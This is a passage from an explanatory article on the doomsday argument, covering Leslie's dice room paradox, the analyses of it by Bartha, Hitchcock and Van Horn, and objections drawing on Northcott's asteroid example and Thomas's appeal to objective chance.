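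The choice between counting years and counting births matters because the number of births per year has changed so much. Under Gott's rule, the median estimate is that the future will be as long as the past. That gives humanity another 200,000 years if we count years, but if we count births it gives another 60 billion births, which would take only about 430 years at the present rate.

When births per day change, the risk per day and the risk per birth can't both be constant. A constant risk per day makes today the most likely day of doom, but a constant risk per birth makes each day's hazard proportional to its number of births, so today may not be the most likely day. Suppose each birth carries a risk of 1 in 383 billion, which makes today's hazard one in a million. If births double every century, so does the hazard, and the most likely day is about 425 years away. The next birth is still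 more likely than any other single birth to be the last, but a day in the distant future will have many more births than today.

If the risk of doom is a constant one in a million a day and births fall by 1% a year, today is the most likely last day. But the next birth is not the most likely last birth, because each later day spreads the same daily risk over fewer births.

For asteroids, a constant risk per day is clearly the better assumption, since their orbits don't depend on how many people are born. Human-made dangers may grow with the population, but births are a poor measure of them. The Cuban Missile Crisis made 1962 much more dangerous than 1961, though the number of births was not many times higher.

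### The dice room

Leslie invented a thought experiment, known as the shooting room or the dice room, that combines a constant risk with rapid growth. *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets* (Bartha and Hitchcock, 1999) describes a version in which an executioner calls one person into a room and rolls two dice. On a double six, the executioner kills everyone in the room and the game ends. On any other roll, the people in the room go free for good, and the executioner calls a new group and rolls again. The second group has nine people, the third 90, the fourth 900, and so on. The groups stand for the generations of a growing population that faces the same risk in every generation.

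Each group has a 1 in 36 chance of dying, or just under 3%. But if the game ends in the fourth round, 900 of the 1,000 people who entered the room have died, and the share is the same 90% if it ends in any other round after the first.

Bartha and Hitchcock imagine a man, George, in the room, waiting for the roll. He puts his chance of dying at 1 in 36. His mother, Tracy, knows that he went in and hears that the game has ended, but not whether he survived. Since 90% of the players died, she puts the chance that he is dead at 90%. Yet a double six was certain to come up sooner or later, so she should have learned nothing from hearing that the game had ended.

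The source of the two figures is easier to see in a shorter game, where the executioner stops after three rounds even if nobody has died. The table shows the average results of playing this game 46,656 times (36 × 36 × 36, chosen so that the results are whole numbers).

| Round | Games that reach it | People who enter | People who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46,656 | 46,656 | 1,296 |
| 2 | 45,360 | 408,240 | 11,340 |
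| 3 | 44,100 | 3,969,000 | 110,250 |
| All rounds | | 4,423,896 | 122,886 |

Exactly 1 in 36 of the people who enter die. Only 3,781 of the games end with a double six, and 122,886 of the 136,396 players in those games die, or 90%. The other 42,875 games end without any deaths and contain 97% of all the players, because each of those games reaches the large third group. George is therefore right to say 1 in 36, and Tracy is right to say 90% if she hears that his game ended with a double six, which is informative and very bad news in the shorter game.

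Raising the limit doesn't change this much. With a limit of 200 rounds and an absurdly large population, the chance of a double six coming up is 99.6%. But for someone who learns that the executioner has called them, the chance that the game ends with a double six is only about 3.1%. The last possible group contains 90% of the population, so anyone who is called is probably in it, and in that case no earlier roll can have been a double six. Kevin Van Horn, a data analyst, gives this result as 10/9 × 1/36 in the online discussion *The Dice Room, Human Extinction, and Consistency of Bayesian Probability Theory*.

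### A game without a limit

Without a limit, a double six is certain to end the game eventually, so there are no safe games to explain the difference between George and Tracy. But the population also has to be infinite, and George can't be equally likely to have each place in an infinite queue.

*Doomsday and the Dice Room Murders* (Van Horn, 2015) uses this to reject the 90% figure. The argument for 90% requires George to be about ten times as likely to belong to each group as to the one before, but probabilities that keep growing tenfold cannot add up to 1. George's chance of dying is 1/36 in every group, so it is 1/36 overall, however he divides his probability among the groups. Bartha and Hitchcock prove that Tracy must also arrive at 1/36 if the probabilities obey countable additivity, because she must consider George more likely to have been in an early group than that group's share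 of the players suggests.

That is mathematically sound, but it is hard to justify if George has no special reason to expect an early place. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* points out that a bookmaker could exploit a whole population that reasoned this way. If 10,000 people each gave themselves a 1% chance of being in the second group, they would all accept bets at those odds. About 100 of them would have to win for the bets to break even, but the second group has only nine members.

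Bartha and Hitchcock therefore offer another solution, in which George has the same infinitesimal probability of being at any place in the queue. George's 1/36 and Tracy's 90% are then both correct. When George learns that he is in the game, the probability that it will ever end falls from 1 to 5/162, or about 3.1%, the same as in the game with a high limit. Multiplying 5/162 by 90% gives George's 1/36.

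*Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* finds a problem with this too. With fair dice, the chance that George's group survives and the next group dies should be 35/36 × 1/36, or 2.7%, but Bartha and Hitchcock's solution implies 1/360, or 0.28%. The lower figure makes sense in a game with a limit, where George is probably in the last possible group, so there may be no next group. Without a limit, there is always a next group if his survives.

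The paper traces the paradox to the average number of players, which is infinite. Each round has ten times as many people as the one before and is 35/36 as likely to happen, so it adds almost ten times as many players to the average. If each group instead has a 35/36 chance of dying, the average falls to about 1.35 players and the conflict disappears. In that game, 72% of players are alone and die in the first round. The other 28% play in games where 90% die. The overall death rate is therefore 35/36, the same as the risk on each roll.

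The human population can't keep growing tenfold forever, so a game with a limit is the better comparison. Even so, Van Horn came to think the dice room is a poor model of extinction. In the story, people exist whether or not the executioner calls them, so being called is evidence that the game has gone on a long time. If humanity goes extinct, however, the later generations never exist.

Van Horn finds that if we instead treat ourselves as drawn at random from all the people who ever live, the chance of extinction in our own generation is about 90%, although the risk in each generation is still 1 in 36. This would be right if the madman in Van Horn's version of the story rolled the dice until the fatal roll came up, and only then kidnapped the right number of people and divided them into groups at random. Olum and Bostrom disagree about whether we should reason about our own existence in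 this way, and the dice room does not settle the question.

### Should a known chance have the last word?

Leslie did not think the dice room refuted the doomsday argument. In *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room*, a post to an online discussion, Hanson (1996) calls the room an explicit counterexample because it describes something we could know that would make the argument irrelevant. According to Hanson, Leslie accepted this but replied that we don't have such knowledge about humanity. Leslie also thought the argument was much weaker if the universe is indeterministic, so that the number of people who will ever live is not yet settled. But Northcott notes that Leslie still expected our birth rank to shift the probabilities somewhat in that case.

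The mathematician William Eckhardt went further and rejected the comparison with a random draw. He argued that you should not regard yourself as a typical player before the roll, because most players lose and your chance of losing is only 1/36, or about 3%. He seems to accept that you could regard yourself as typical once the game is over. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* objects that you would then put your chance of losing at 1/36 before the roll while knowing that you will put it at 90% or more after the game. If you know that you will later have good reason to believe something, you should arguably believe it now.

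Eckhardt also asked how a random draw could include people who don't exist yet. Franceschi (2009), in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, illustrates this with an urn. Someone tosses a coin and puts ten numbered balls in the urn. If the coin landed heads, they will add another 990 balls later. You draw a ball before then and get number 5. The probability was 1 in 10 either way, so you have learned nothing about the coin. If all the balls had been in the urn from the start, the same draw would have been strong evidence for tails.

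Franceschi sees no objective way to choose between the two urns. The urn filled later seems the closer match when future dice rolls will decide whether later generations exist. But defenders of the self-sampling assumption can reply that it is a rule for reasoning and doesn't require a draw to have happened at a particular time.

Northcott tests the doomsday argument against a large, known risk. In the example, astronomers discover an asteroid that will reach Earth in a few days and has a 50% chance of hitting it, which would kill everyone. A second asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Mars. If our birth rank changes the first probability but not the second, we must make different predictions about two asteroids for which we have the same physical evidence. If it changes neither, the doomsday argument is irrelevant.

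Northcott says the argument would lower the chance of a collision with Earth, because it predicts that humanity will last much longer than a few days. The standard calculation instead makes a collision more likely. If humanity would reach a total of 120 billion people without one, our rank of 60 billion doubles the odds of a collision, raising its probability from 50% to 67%. Northcott's objection applies equally to an increase.

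Thomas's *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021) gives a general reason to stay at 50%. It starts from the philosopher David Lewis's *Principal Principle*, which says that you should normally match your beliefs to the chances you know. If you know that a coin is fair, you should give heads a probability of 1/2, unless you have other information, such as a glimpse of the result. It is difficult to say what else you may know about yourself and still match your beliefs to the chances.

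Thomas answers that the chances should guide people who know exactly who they are and when they live. He argues that this is the ordinary case, since people who apply the principle to a coin toss usually know their own names and roughly what day it is. A version that worked only for people without any such knowledge would be almost useless.

In Thomas's example, there is a 50% chance that humanity ends after 100 billion people and a 50% chance that it reaches 100 quadrillion. You learn that you are the 70 billionth person. On the usual doomsday calculation, this makes the early end a million times more probable relative to the late one. Thomas accepts this factor but holds that 50% is the right answer *after* you learn your rank, so before that you should have given odds of a million to one in favour of the late end. He defends these odds, which sound ridiculously confident, by pointing out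 how strange your position would have been, since you would have known almost nothing about who you were or when you lived.

By the same reasoning, if the known hazard is one in a million per day, the probability of doom today is one in a million, not 3.8 in a million. Thomas also doesn't need Leslie's distinction between deterministic and indeterministic universes, because he allows heads to have a chance of 1/2 even if exact physics would predict the result of the toss.

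Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour*, reach a similar result in simple cases using the same cancellation as Olum. Thomas reaches it without the self-indication assumption and, like Bostrom, doubts that you can treat your own existence as evidence.

His argument applies only to known chances, but most estimates of extinction risk are judgements made under uncertainty. If such a judgement already reflects our place in history, the doomsday argument fails, as in Dieks's objection. If it doesn't, the doomsday argument works, but Thomas doubts that we have a good grasp of what would seem likely to someone who had no idea who they were or when they lived.

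Thomas is most troubled by the possibility that we may not be able to tell exactly who we are. A large enough universe could contain distant people whose lives and surroundings match ours in every detail we can observe. Suppose the late end in his example involved a million widely separated copies of the 100 billion people who would exist if humanity ended early. You couldn't tell from your birth rank which copy you were, and under Thomas's principle you would then be extremely confident in the late end, despite the known 50% chance. He accepts this consequence, but adds that the copies make no difference for an ordinary coin toss, as long as their number doesn't depend on how the coin lands.
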